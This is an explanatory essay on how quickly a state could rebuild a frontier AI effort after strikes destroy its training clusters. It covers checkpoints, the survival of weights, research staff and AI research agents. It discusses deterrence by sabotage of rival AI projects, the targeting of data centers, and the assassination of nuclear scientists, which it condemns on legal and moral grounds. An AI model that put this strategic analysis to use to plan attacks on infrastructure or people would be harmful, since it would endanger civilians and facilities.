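# How quickly a state could rebuild a frontier AI effort after losing its compute

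## What does a state lose when its training clusters are destroyed?

A frontier AI effort consists of the people, chips, data centers, software and data that a state or its companies use to develop the most capable AI models. Much of the equipment is in a few very large facilities. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry through satellite images and permits, estimates in *AI data centers* that 86 sites held 44% of the world's compute, or computing power for AI, in September 2026. An attack on such sites would leave the state with only part of what it had before. Replacing the rest is usually called reconstitution, whether or not the program returns in its old form.

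Interest in how long rebuilding would take comes mostly from a debate about deterrence. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and use it to dominate everyone else. Other powers would sabotage the project, first through covert action and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by physically attacking data centers. The paper calls the resulting deterrence regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects its rivals to wreck the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*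 (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that MAIM relies on the threat to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

The case for MAIM depends partly on AI infrastructure being slow to replace. Hendrycks and Khoja write that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They intend MAIM to hold off superintelligence only for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. The scheme would look much weaker if a state could recover from a strike in six months than if recovery took five years. Algorithmic progress may also continue after the clusters are gone because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, it does not depend on big clusters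 in particular places. Other critiques, including *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, express doubt that the threat is credible. Iran's 2026 strikes on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, which Vogt and Kollars describe for the Modern War Institute, provide some wartime experience to draw on.

### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called the model's weights. In training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with billions or trillions more examples.

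The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into two main stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad base of knowledge. It takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips, the specialised processors that carry out the calculations. Post-training then refines the model with selected data, human feedback and problems whose answers a computer can check. It needs less compute and more human labour. During a large run the chips must constantly exchange results, so developers pack them together on fast networks in a training cluster. Techniques for spreading a run over several sites have loosened this requirement for many projects. Engineers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model from which they can resume after a breakdown.

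Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model to get answers or work, which is called inference. Running one copy takes only a small fraction of the chips used to train the model, but a company with hundreds of millions of users must run many copies. Developers can also improve a finished model through further fine-tuning, without repeating pre-training. A state that kept its weights could therefore make some progress with far fewer chips.

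Final training runs seem to use only a minority of the compute that AI companies devote to research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final runs behind its released models. The rest went to trying out ideas at various scales, producing synthetic data, and training models that were never released. The share spent on final runs was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but final runs were a minority of the spending at all three. A state that loses its clusters loses the compute it used for experiments as well as for final runs, so its search for further improvements slows down. But it could retrain one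 of its current models without repeating most of the experiments that led to it.

Largely the same chips are used for research, training and inference. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and development and inference. Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data center team, said "Let's stop talking about training versus inference", because the models now run and train more or less continuously (Sri Muppidi, *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips*, The Information).

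A May 2026 deal shows how quickly chips can be switched to a new user and a new purpose. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI built Colossus 1, a cluster of more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, for its own models. In *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), SpaceXAI announced that it was giving Anthropic, a competitor, access to the cluster, and that Anthropic planned to use it to serve Claude subscribers. According to Upstox, Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said that Claude would start running there "in the next few days", and Musk said that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to a newer cluster.

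It is easier to use training compute for inference than the reverse. Colossus 1 mixes several generations of chips, and Tom's Hardware described this design as structurally inefficient for training, which needs tight synchronisation, but perfectly workable for inference, which does not. So a state whose surviving chips were scattered among many mid-sized sites could probably run its existing models on them with little trouble, but training a larger successor there would be harder.

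### Which parts can be copied, and which can only be moved

Roughly speaking, a strike destroys the hardware of a frontier AI effort, and everything else survives. But copying a part is different from moving it, and a few parts allow only one of the two.

| Part | Can the state copy it? | Can the state move it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | No, a factory must make each one | Yes, if they survive |
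| Networks inside the cluster | No | Yes, along with the chips |
| Buildings and cooling | No | Hardly |
| Power supply | No | Some generators, but not a grid connection |
| Weights and checkpoints | Yes | Yes |
| Code | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Yes, though the volumes are large | Yes |
| People | No, and newcomers take years to train | Yes |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why chips differ from files. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, and while one user has that capacity nobody else can have it. Any number of people can use the same data and algorithms at once, and it is difficult to control who uses them once they are public. The paper applies this difference to regulation, arguing that governments can keep someone away from chips much more easily than from ideas. The difference also matters in an attack, because destroying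 a chip removes its capacity from the world, while a model is lost only if no copy of its weights survives.

Nobody can duplicate an experienced researcher, but researchers seldom need to be near the chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Their staff reach it over a network. A strike on a data center would endanger the technicians and guards who work there far more than the people who design the models.

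A strike on data centers is therefore most likely to take away chips, buildings and power, though it may not take all three at once. Damage to a site's electricity or cooling can shut it down for weeks while leaving most of its chips usable. The state may then choose between repairing the site and moving the chips to another one.

### Four cases of loss

Estimates of recovery time disagree in part because their authors have different attacks in mind. Four cases cover most of the range.

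In the mildest case, the state loses a few large sites. This can be a disaster for the company that relied on them. Epoch AI compares chips of different types using H100-equivalents, which *AI Chip Sales* defines as the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a standard model of 2023 and 2024, with the same peak speed on paper. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. OpenAI used about 1.7 million in all at the end of 2025. A country as large as the United States could bear the loss of a few sites more easily. When the world's chip makers had delivered about 15 million H100-equivalents, 13 large American data centers held about 15% of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so most of the compute was elsewhere.

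Losing most national compute is a much more serious case, and it extends well beyond the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers, and uses such as social media recommendation systems. A country could therefore lose every cluster of its leading laboratory and still have a good deal of compute left. But a state that keeps nearly all its AI chips in three or four places would go straight from the first case to this one.

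In the third case, a state loses most of its national compute and is also cut off from new chips by factory damage, a blockade or an export ban. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, which means about two thirds of the stock at the end of that year was new. While growth is that fast, a state can soon replace a large loss if it still receives its share of new chips, but without them it has only the compute that survived.

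Finally, the attacker may keep destroying new sites as they open. The state may then regain little, even if it has money, engineers and even chips, unless it can defend or hide what it builds or spread it over many small sites. In this case, the time needed to build one data center is a poor guide to recovery, which depends on how long the attacker is able and willing to continue.

### Three clocks

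Recovery can be measured as the time until the surviving models run again for at least some users, the time until the state regains the amount of compute it had on the day of the attack, or how much the attack delays the program in reaching a given capability. MAIM concerns the third measure, since its purpose is to postpone capabilities that do not exist yet.

A made-up example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a state has 1 million H100-equivalents and its stock triples every year. An attack destroys 80% of the stock, leaving 200,000. A copy of the weights survives, and within a week engineers have the best model running on the remaining chips, though for far fewer users. Suppose also that the next big advance needs a stock of 9 million, which the state would have reached in two years without the attack. How long it takes now depends on the supply of new chips and of places to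 put them.

| After the attack | Models run again | Old compute regained | Delay to the 9 million mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New chips keep arriving on the original schedule | 1 week | about 6 months | about 1 month |
| Regaining the old stock takes 18 months, then it triples yearly as before | 1 week | 18 months | 18 months |
| Regaining the old stock takes 18 months, then it only doubles yearly | 1 week | 18 months | about 2 years and 8 months |

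In the first row, the delay is shorter than the time it took to recover because the loss stays fixed at 800,000 chips while the total stock grows. After *t* years the state would have 3^*t* million chips without the attack and 3^*t* − 0.8 million with it. The missing chips are most of the stock at the start, but less than a tenth of it by the time the total is near 9 million. In the second row, the state is back at its old level after a year and a half, but without the attack it would by then have had 5.2 million H100-equivalents, more than five times as many. In the third row, it regains its old stock on the same day as in the second, but falls further behind every year.

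In the example, capability depends only on the stock of chips, but better algorithms would also let a program do more with the same chips. If the surviving researchers kept finding them, the state could reach the same capability with fewer than 9 million H100-equivalents, and the delay would be shorter in all three rows. How much shorter depends on how much progress the researchers could make after losing most of their chips for experiments.

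## Would the trained models survive?

The example above assumed that a copy of the weights survived the attack. For a model already in use this is fairly safe, because the file takes minutes to copy and operators need a copy wherever they run the model. A model still in training is more exposed. Its latest version may exist only in storage attached to the training cluster, and an attacker who wants to stop a bid for dominance would probably aim at that model.

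### What the files contain

Developers give a model's size as its number of parameters, which here means the same as its weights. A common format stores each one in two bytes, so a one-trillion-parameter model's weights fill about 2 terabytes (TB).

A full checkpoint is larger because resuming a run takes more than the weights. Adam, a common optimizer (the part of the training program that adjusts the weights), keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the direction of recent adjustments and one of their size. The program uses four bytes to store each average and another four for a more precise master copy of the weight.

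| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size for one trillion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights as used in calculations | 2 | 2 TB |
| Precise master copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's first running average | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's second running average | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

This agrees with *LLMTailor* (2026), which puts a checkpoint at seven or more times the size of the two-byte weights. According to the same paper, training can become unstable if engineers resume it without the running averages.

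Real checkpoints differ a little. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, leave out the two-byte copy and rebuild it from the master copy on loading. Their checkpoint for a model of 166.7 billion parameters takes up about 2 TB, or 12 bytes per parameter. It also records the step number, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generator, which take up almost no space. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection AI, gives a checkpoint size of 7.7 TB for a model of 501 billion parameters, or about 15 bytes per parameter.

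A link that carries 100 gigabits per second would copy a 14 TB checkpoint in about 19 minutes, and the weights alone in under three minutes. Few links run at full speed for an entire transfer, but even at a tenth of that speed, copying the checkpoint would take only about three hours. The checkpoint also fits on one large hard disk.

### Saving a run in progress

Engineers already save checkpoints often because large clusters often break down. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), from Lablup, a South Korean company that makes software for AI clusters, describes training a 102-billion-parameter model on a 504-chip cluster. For most of the run, the system saved a checkpoint of about 1.3 TB every 2.2 hours. Twenty-three sessions ended abnormally. Each lost an average of 0.98 hours of training, and reloading typically took another 31 minutes.

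A standard formula gives the best interval between saves. Suppose each save holds up training for a time δ, saves come at intervals of *T*, and the cluster fails on average once every *M* hours. Saving then wastes a share δ/*T* of the time. Each failure loses half an interval of work on average, which wastes a further *T*/(2*M*). The total waste is smallest when *T* = √(2δ*M*). Lablup estimates that a save took 18 seconds and that failures came 56.2 hours apart, which gives a best interval of 45 minutes, about a third of the one used.

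Reflection AI saved more often. It trained its Beam model on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days and wrote a full checkpoint every 250 steps, or roughly every 13 minutes of training. The run recovered 103 times. A typical restart took about an hour in all, mostly because the cluster was slow to return to full speed. Reflection AI also mentions several power failures that made every chip unusable at once, but the checkpoint files survived, so the model was not lost.

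An attack may also destroy the storage, which the formula doesn't account for. The amount of training lost then depends on the age of the newest copy at another site. Sending a 14 TB checkpoint elsewhere every hour would occupy a 100-gigabit link for about a third of the time and limit the loss to less than an hour and a half of training. Daily copies would limit it to a little over a day. Either loss is small in a run of several weeks, so an unfinished model can survive if engineers have been copying it to another site.

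It is hard to tell how many developers do. Lablup kept its checkpoints and training data on the same storage system. Most research on checkpoints is about faster recovery from ordinary faults. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026), for instance, describes keeping two checkpoints in case a failed save ruins one. In *TierCheck*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) go further and spread copies over several kinds of storage to protect against failures ranging from a crashed chip to the outage of a whole cluster. They tested this on models of up to 40 billion parameters.

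The state would also have to resume the run on whatever chips it had left, probably in a different arrangement. Older formats tied each piece of a checkpoint to the chip that had held it. Tao and colleagues instead label each piece by its place in the model, so a differently arranged cluster can load it. They give no measurements of such a restart, however. Reflection AI changed the size of its training system several times during the last stage of Beam's training without losing any progress. The main difficulty would be speed. On a tenth of the chips, Beam's first 22 days of training would have taken about seven months if speed fell in proportion to the number of chips.

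### Where the copies are

Chips can run a model only if its weights are in their own memory or close by, so every site that serves the model holds a copy. A popular model runs at many sites, which often belong to different companies. When Anthropic agreed to serve Claude from Colossus 1, for example, it had to put Claude's weights in a competitor's data center. To erase a widely used model, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of these sites and any backups, and some may be in other countries.

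Copies at serving sites may not be as good as the original. To save memory and time, developers often round the weights to fewer digits, a step called quantization. Reflection AI prepares Beam for use at eight or four bits per weight instead of sixteen. A rounded copy can still answer questions almost as well, but it is a worse starting point for further training and lacks the optimizer's averages.

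An unreleased model has no customers, so there are no serving sites holding copies of it. It may exist in one cluster and one backup, or only in the cluster. Even if every copy were lost, the state could retrain the model without repeating most of the experiments behind it. In Beam's case, losing everything at the end of pre-training would have meant repeating about three weeks of work on 6,144 chips. That would be expensive but not catastrophic, provided the state could find the chips.

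### Guarding against theft and against destruction

Keeping few copies of a model's weights in few places is the best protection against theft, but a developer needs several copies far apart for the weights to survive an attack. Published advice on securing weights deals almost entirely with theft.

The most detailed guidance comes from RAND (2024), an American research institute, which interviewed 32 experts on security and AI. RAND defines five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. At the second level, RAND already considers it critical to move all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems. The fourth level adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. RAND lists backup and recovery tools under the protection of assets other than weights. It acknowledges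 that keeping a model available also matters, but leaves this outside the report's scope.

Limiting the rate of output makes theft slower, but it slows backups too. A thief would need a month to copy a 2 TB file through a channel limited to 6 megabits per second. The owner would also need a month to back up that file, and seven months to back up a full checkpoint, by which time the training run would be over.

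Later work has done little to close this gap. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes six layers of protection for AI data centers, including physical access and geopolitics. She too focuses mostly on intruders who steal weights or training data, and discusses outages mainly in terms of lost money and reputation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want states to guard weights from terrorists and other rogue actors even while threatening one another's data centers. These aims are compatible because MAIM is meant to prevent the next model and can work even if the current one survives.

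Encryption removes much of the conflict. A thief can't read an encrypted disk without the key, so a developer could keep disks in several distant vaults, off any network, and guard the keys much more closely. The keys also need backups, but they are tiny, and the developer could split a key among five people so that any three can restore it. Every extra vault still adds staff who might be bribed or deceived, and RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at its second security level. Two or three such disks would probably be enough for a finished model. Copies of a model still in training go out of date within hours, so the developer must either accept an older copy or keep a fast connection open to a second site, which needs the same protection as the first.

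### What the surviving weights are good for

To run its best model again, a state needs only the weights, some chips, and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how its layers fit together. RAND points out that the architecture is a small amount of information that many engineers know, and that it may be possible to work it out from the weights.

The state could also adapt the model to new tasks by fine-tuning, which can take little compute when the change is small. And it could train smaller models from the large one through distillation, in which the small model, or student, learns to match the probabilities that the large one, or teacher, assigns to each possible next word. This gives the student much more information per example than the correct word alone. Reflection AI used a version of distillation to merge several specialised teachers into Beam. A state short of chips could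 use distillation to get a model that is weaker than its best one but can serve many more people.

Large improvements could require much more compute. Post-training used to need far less compute than pre-training, but this is no longer true of every model. Beam's post-training consisted mainly of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. That stage ran for about four weeks on about 10,500 chips, more than twice the chip time of pre-training, and Reflection AI saw no sign of a plateau as it added compute. A state left with only its weights would not have to repeat pre-training, but it would lack the compute for reinforcement learning on this scale. It might manage part of the work on scattered chips, because about 80% of the resources went to inference, which means running the model on the tasks.

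The weights help least with the next large model. A bigger model has a different shape, so engineers cannot load the old weights into it directly. They can start a new model from parts of an old one, but the benefit may fade. Tao and colleagues decided against one such method because, in an earlier study, the head start did not last through a longer training run. The old model can still write code, produce training data and check results for its successor, but the successor needs a training cluster.

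### Models that anyone can download

A state that lost every copy of its own models would not have to start from nothing, because some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Beam, one of these open-weight models, takes up about 1 TB at two bytes per parameter. Reflection AI describes it as competitive with GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model that is also open. If the United States lost its own models, it could therefore use Chinese ones, and China could likewise use American ones. Nobody can recall a published file, so any state can fall back on open-weight models as long as it has chips to run them and either a connection to the outside world or a copy made in advance.

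The published models a state could fall back on are less capable than those at the frontier. The NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, notes that the models developers open to the public are not always their most advanced. Published files also tend to lack the optimizer's averages and the training data, and a government may not trust a rival's model with sensitive work. But a state could keep improving its models for years after an attack without training a large one itself, by downloading better ones as developers abroad publish them. It would gain no lead this way, because its rivals can download the same files.

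### What is easier to lose

The other data on the storage systems gets less attention than the weights, though some of it is much larger. Reflection AI started from 245 billion web pages. Even at 10 kilobytes each, these would fill about 2,500 TB and take more than two days to copy over a 100-gigabit link. Many of the pages could be collected again, but the filtering would be harder to repeat. The team built separate filters for mathematics, code, science and other text, and found that standard filters would have discarded 80 to 88% of the technical material it kept from the web. The finished dataset is far smaller. It has 13.7 trillion distinct tokens (words or parts of words), which would fill about 55 TB if each takes four bytes. Reflection AI keeps its finished datasets in cloud storage and copies them to the cluster for each run, so they could survive the loss of the cluster.

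The South Korean government was less careful. In September 2025 a fire at its data center in Daejeon destroyed more than 850 TB of data that had no backup (Jennings-Trace, 2025, *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*). Copying all of it at 100 gigabits per second would have taken about 19 hours. State auditors blamed illegal electrical work by an unregistered contractor, a poor first response, and weak arrangements for backup and recovery (김, 2026, *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*). Repairing those arrangements is slow, and the government plans to have disaster recovery in place for 97 major systems by 2028 and to close the center in 2030 (한, 2026, *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도*).

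An AI company would probably do better than this with its main datasets and its code, which engineers routinely copy between machines. But the 2026 attacks on data centers of Amazon and the Russian technology company Yandex also caused data loss. The most likely losses are things that people don't think of as valuable until they are gone, such as logs of failed experiments, test tasks, settings and internal tools. Even a small item can stop a large system, as when expired login credentials crashed Beam's training job. Reflection AI's engineers kept a shared logbook of every failure and its fix, which later shifts searched when the same fault came back. Without such records, a team would have to rely on memory.

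## Would the researchers and their know-how survive?

Most of the people in a frontier AI effort work away from its data centers, so they would probably survive an attack on those sites. Researchers can also leave a threatened city within hours and resume work anywhere with a good internet connection. An attacker would have to find them one at a time.

A state that still has its experts doesn't have to train new ones, which can take years. This is one of the main reasons to expect a quick recovery. But the argument depends on the experts staying in the program and being able to do useful work with few chips. If many of them left, recovery would depend on how quickly newcomers could learn what the experts knew.

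### Tacit knowledge

Part of what a team knows is in its code, papers and logbooks. The rest is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by doing the work and that documents do not fully convey. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, is the best-known study of tacit knowledge in weapons work. It examines whether the world could lose the ability to build nuclear weapons even though the physics is widely published.

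Their first evidence is that the original task was much harder than the physicists expected. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because the engineering had turned out to be so difficult.

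MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said that even their best computer models left out some physics, so they needed judgment to know which results to trust. One had tried and failed to capture this judgment in a classified textbook. A new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty.

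The third kind of evidence comes from countries that tried to copy an atomic bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design, but Soviet scientists still needed four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it (Mackenzie and Spinardi, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*). Some of that time went into producing plutonium, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from a lack of skill. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and took several years to make it work.

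The two authors argue that such skills decay when people don't practise them, and die out if nobody trains successors. A country that wanted the bomb again would then have to reinvent much of it. But they are describing a break of about two generations. A state that lost its clusters would probably be without them for months or years, and its engineers would hardly forget how to train a model in that time. Their knowledge would be more likely to fall out of date. Very large clusters have faults that smaller ones don't, and a team that spent two years on small clusters would miss the chance to learn about faults in the newest large ones.

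AI know-how is probably also easier to regain than nuclear know-how. MacKenzie and Spinardi list several things that help a newcomer, such as knowing that the task is possible, being able to buy tools that earlier programs had to build, and having experience in a related civilian industry. AI developers have all of these, along with published research and open-weight models they can study. They can also run many small experiments in a week, whereas nuclear weapons designers had few chances to learn from their mistakes because tests were expensive and politically sensitive.

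### How fast new laboratories have caught up

Opinions differ on how many people have the critical skills. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive thinks companies offering enormous salaries are betting on a "medium-sized handful" of people to make the breakthroughs. Altman himself estimated that many thousands could. He had an interest in giving a high number, since rivals were bidding for his staff.

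New laboratories offer better evidence, and several have caught up quickly once they had chips. Elon Musk announced xAI, now SpaceXAI, in July 2023. Its Grok 3 model, released 19 months later, was close to the best of its time. In *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital lists xAI among five "finalists" that had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 and could fund further scaling. The company hired its first researchers from established laboratories, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so they brought much of the tacit knowledge with them.

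DeepSeek is a harder test because it hired mostly young graduates of Chinese universities. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023, and in January 2025 it released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. The R1 paper has about 200 authors. DeepSeek had a head start in hardware, since Liang's hedge fund had bought thousands of advanced Nvidia chips before American export controls began. A capable team with chips seems able to learn most of the craft in a year or two, even without veterans of the leading companies.

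In a more recent case, two former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024, and by 2026 it had trained a model called Beam. Beam does not match the best closed models, which makes it a somewhat weaker result after about two years. Sequoia Capital also lists Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, both founded by former OpenAI leaders, among the companies that claim talent rather than raw compute as their advantage. Investors' willingness to back these companies suggests that they think experienced people are scarce, but it doesn't show that such people can do without large clusters.

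All these laboratories were catching up with work others had already done, so they could read papers, study published models, and avoid approaches that had failed elsewhere. A state rebuilding after an attack could learn from its own past work in a similar way, and would be in a better position than those laboratories if it still had its team, code and weights. So once chips are available, I expect a lack of know-how to delay its return to the old level by less than the year and a half that DeepSeek and xAI needed. Going beyond that level could be harder, because there may be nobody to copy.

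### Killing scientists

Some states have tried to stop weapons programs by attacking the people in them. In *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, Jordan and Whitlark draw on data about nearly 100 cases of states targeting nuclear scientists between 1944 and 2025. They conclude that removing individual experts may delay a program but may not effectively prevent proliferation.

Iran is the most prominent case. The Institute for Science and International Security, in *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, counts six scientists killed before the war of June 2025, mostly between 2010 and 2012 and in 2020. It considers these losses disruptive in the short term but manageable in the long term. Israel killed many more during the war. Jordan and Whitlark report at least 14, and the Institute identifies 19 dead, 11 of whom the Israeli military named as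 senior nuclear scientists. The Institute found no evidence linking the other eight to the weapons program. One was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list, and another may have died only because of an explosion in the building next door.

The Institute expects recovery to be much harder this time. The 11 had an average age of 60, and nine had worked on Amad, the weapons program that Iran officially ended around 2003. Because the work was secret, probably only a few people knew how all the parts fitted together. Israel also destroyed a copy of the program's archive and threatened to kill a much larger group of scientists if they worked on nuclear weapons. Iranian officials replied that hundreds of others could take over, though the president of a university that lost five scientists admitted that replacing them would take time.

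I find the Institute's case plausible but incomplete. Ten of the 11 had university posts, and the Institute describes the universities as a recruiting pool for the program, so the dead had probably passed on some of what they knew. Israel also bombed nuclear facilities at the same time, and nobody has measured how much delay the killings alone caused. More killings followed in 2026, including that of the head of the organization the Institute links to the weapons program. Experts cited by the radio station WHMI say Iran can replace its staff more easily than their expertise. They also fear that nuclear knowledge could spread if the regime loses control.

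William Tobey, a former American nonproliferation official, had doubted the value of assassinating scientists long before. His *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (2012) describes such plots as acts of desperation by states that see no military or diplomatic option. After Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the former leader of Iran's weapons program, was killed, *Four ways the killing of Iran's nuclear scientist will undercut US national security* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2020) quoted Tobey's view that weapons programs have "hundreds of key people" and that killing a few will not halt them. The deaths might frighten others away, but Iranian scientists had known about the danger for years. Bombing equipment doesn't remove the scientists either, and Iraq's scientists carried on after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981.

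If Altman is roughly right about the number of capable people, killing a few would damage an AI program less than a secret nuclear one. AI researchers change employers often, publish some of their work, and share code with large teams. An AI company that shared its most important methods with only a handful of people would be more vulnerable to resignations as well as violence.

The legal and moral objections would remain even if the killings worked. Under the law of war, armed forces may not deliberately attack civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the International Committee of the Red Cross does not normally count weapons research as direct participation. In peacetime, a state that kills another country's researchers has almost no legal defense. Tobey notes that even scientists in illicit weapons programs differ from terrorists, so arguments for killing terrorists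 do not automatically apply to them. *Israel Tried to 'Eliminate' Iran's Nuclear Program By Killing Scientists* (2019), an article in The National Interest, points to a double standard, since Western countries would call the same acts murder or terrorism if the victims were Israeli or American.

The objections are even stronger for AI. Most researchers at the leading companies are civilians working on products with hundreds of millions of users, and many are citizens of third countries. Killing them would also be far more provocative than damaging machines, so it would poorly suit a scheme like MAIM, which is meant to keep rivalry from turning into war.

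### Losing people without violence

A program can lose its experts to emigration. Many Russian engineers went abroad after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That December, the Russian minister for digital development, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the staff of Russian IT companies, had left the country that year and not returned. Yandex's Dutch parent company later sold its Russian business and became Nebius, which rents out AI chips from data centers in Europe and America. Many of Nebius's engineers had worked for Yandex in Russia.

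Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026), names this brain drain and the lack of advanced chips as the two things holding back Russian AI. He cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Both problems began at about the same time, so we can't tell from the estimate how much of the gap each caused. Russia was also behind the frontier before the war.

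Losing compute and losing researchers can also reinforce each other. Researchers want to work where they can run large experiments, and foreign companies will pay them well to do so. A state that lost its clusters could therefore lose some of its best people over the following year, even if the attack hurt none of them. It could offer them money, appeal to their patriotism or forbid them to leave, but without chips it would have trouble keeping them productive. The risk is greatest for a country whose researchers can easily get visas elsewhere, and lower if the attack makes them want to stay and help.

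### When the models do the research

AI is doing a growing share of the research labor so far treated here as human. Anthropic reported in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year, and worked alongside people on more than 90% of it. About 30,000 AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks largely on their own) ran on its main internal platform at any one time, though none of the work was fully autonomous.

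These agents exist only while chips are running them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that carrying out research now takes almost no human time but still takes compute. In one of the company's experiments, a team of agents worked on an open problem in AI safety for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour. They closed 97% of the gap they were trying to close, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. At the same hourly price, 30,000 agents would cost about $16 million a day. The real figure is probably lower, because many agents do lighter work, but running them would still strain a program with a fraction of its chips left. The program would also have to choose between running agents and running the experiments they propose.

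METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to AI, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If all of the speed-up came from AI labor, losing that labor would cut the pace by about half. The estimate is uncertain, and outsiders cannot check it well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

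Redwood Research guesses, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that the pace of progress doubles when research labor becomes about five times faster, which allows a rough estimate of the effect of a partial loss. If the pace is proportional to *L*^α, where *L* is the amount of research labor, and having five times as much labor has the same effect as having labor five times as fast, then 5^α = 2 and α ≈ 0.43. If people supply one unit of labor and AI supplies four, a strike that removes 80% of the AI labor cuts *L* from 5 to 1.8. The pace then falls from 2 to about 1.3 times what people would achieve without AI, a drop of roughly a third. The loss of compute for experiments, which this estimate leaves out, would slow progress further.

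Anthropic had earlier estimated a much smaller effect from AI labor. Its staff estimated in March 2026 that AI let them produce about four times as much, but the company thought that doubling the pace of overall progress would take roughly ten times the boost it had observed. By those numbers, a fourfold boost makes progress about 30% faster, and losing all of it would slow progress by slightly less than a quarter. METR's later finding is closer to Redwood Research's guess than to Anthropic's estimate, although Claude had also improved by then.

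Even under the larger estimate, a program would not have to start from zero. Anthropic's people made rapid progress in 2024 with little help from AI, and most of them would still be there. They also still choose what to work on and decide which results to trust, the tasks Claude does worst. But they may be less able to do the rest themselves than they once were. One Anthropic employee mentions not having written any code for about five months. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right about unpractised skills, a company that hands its coding and experiments to AI for several years will gradually lose the ability to do them without it.

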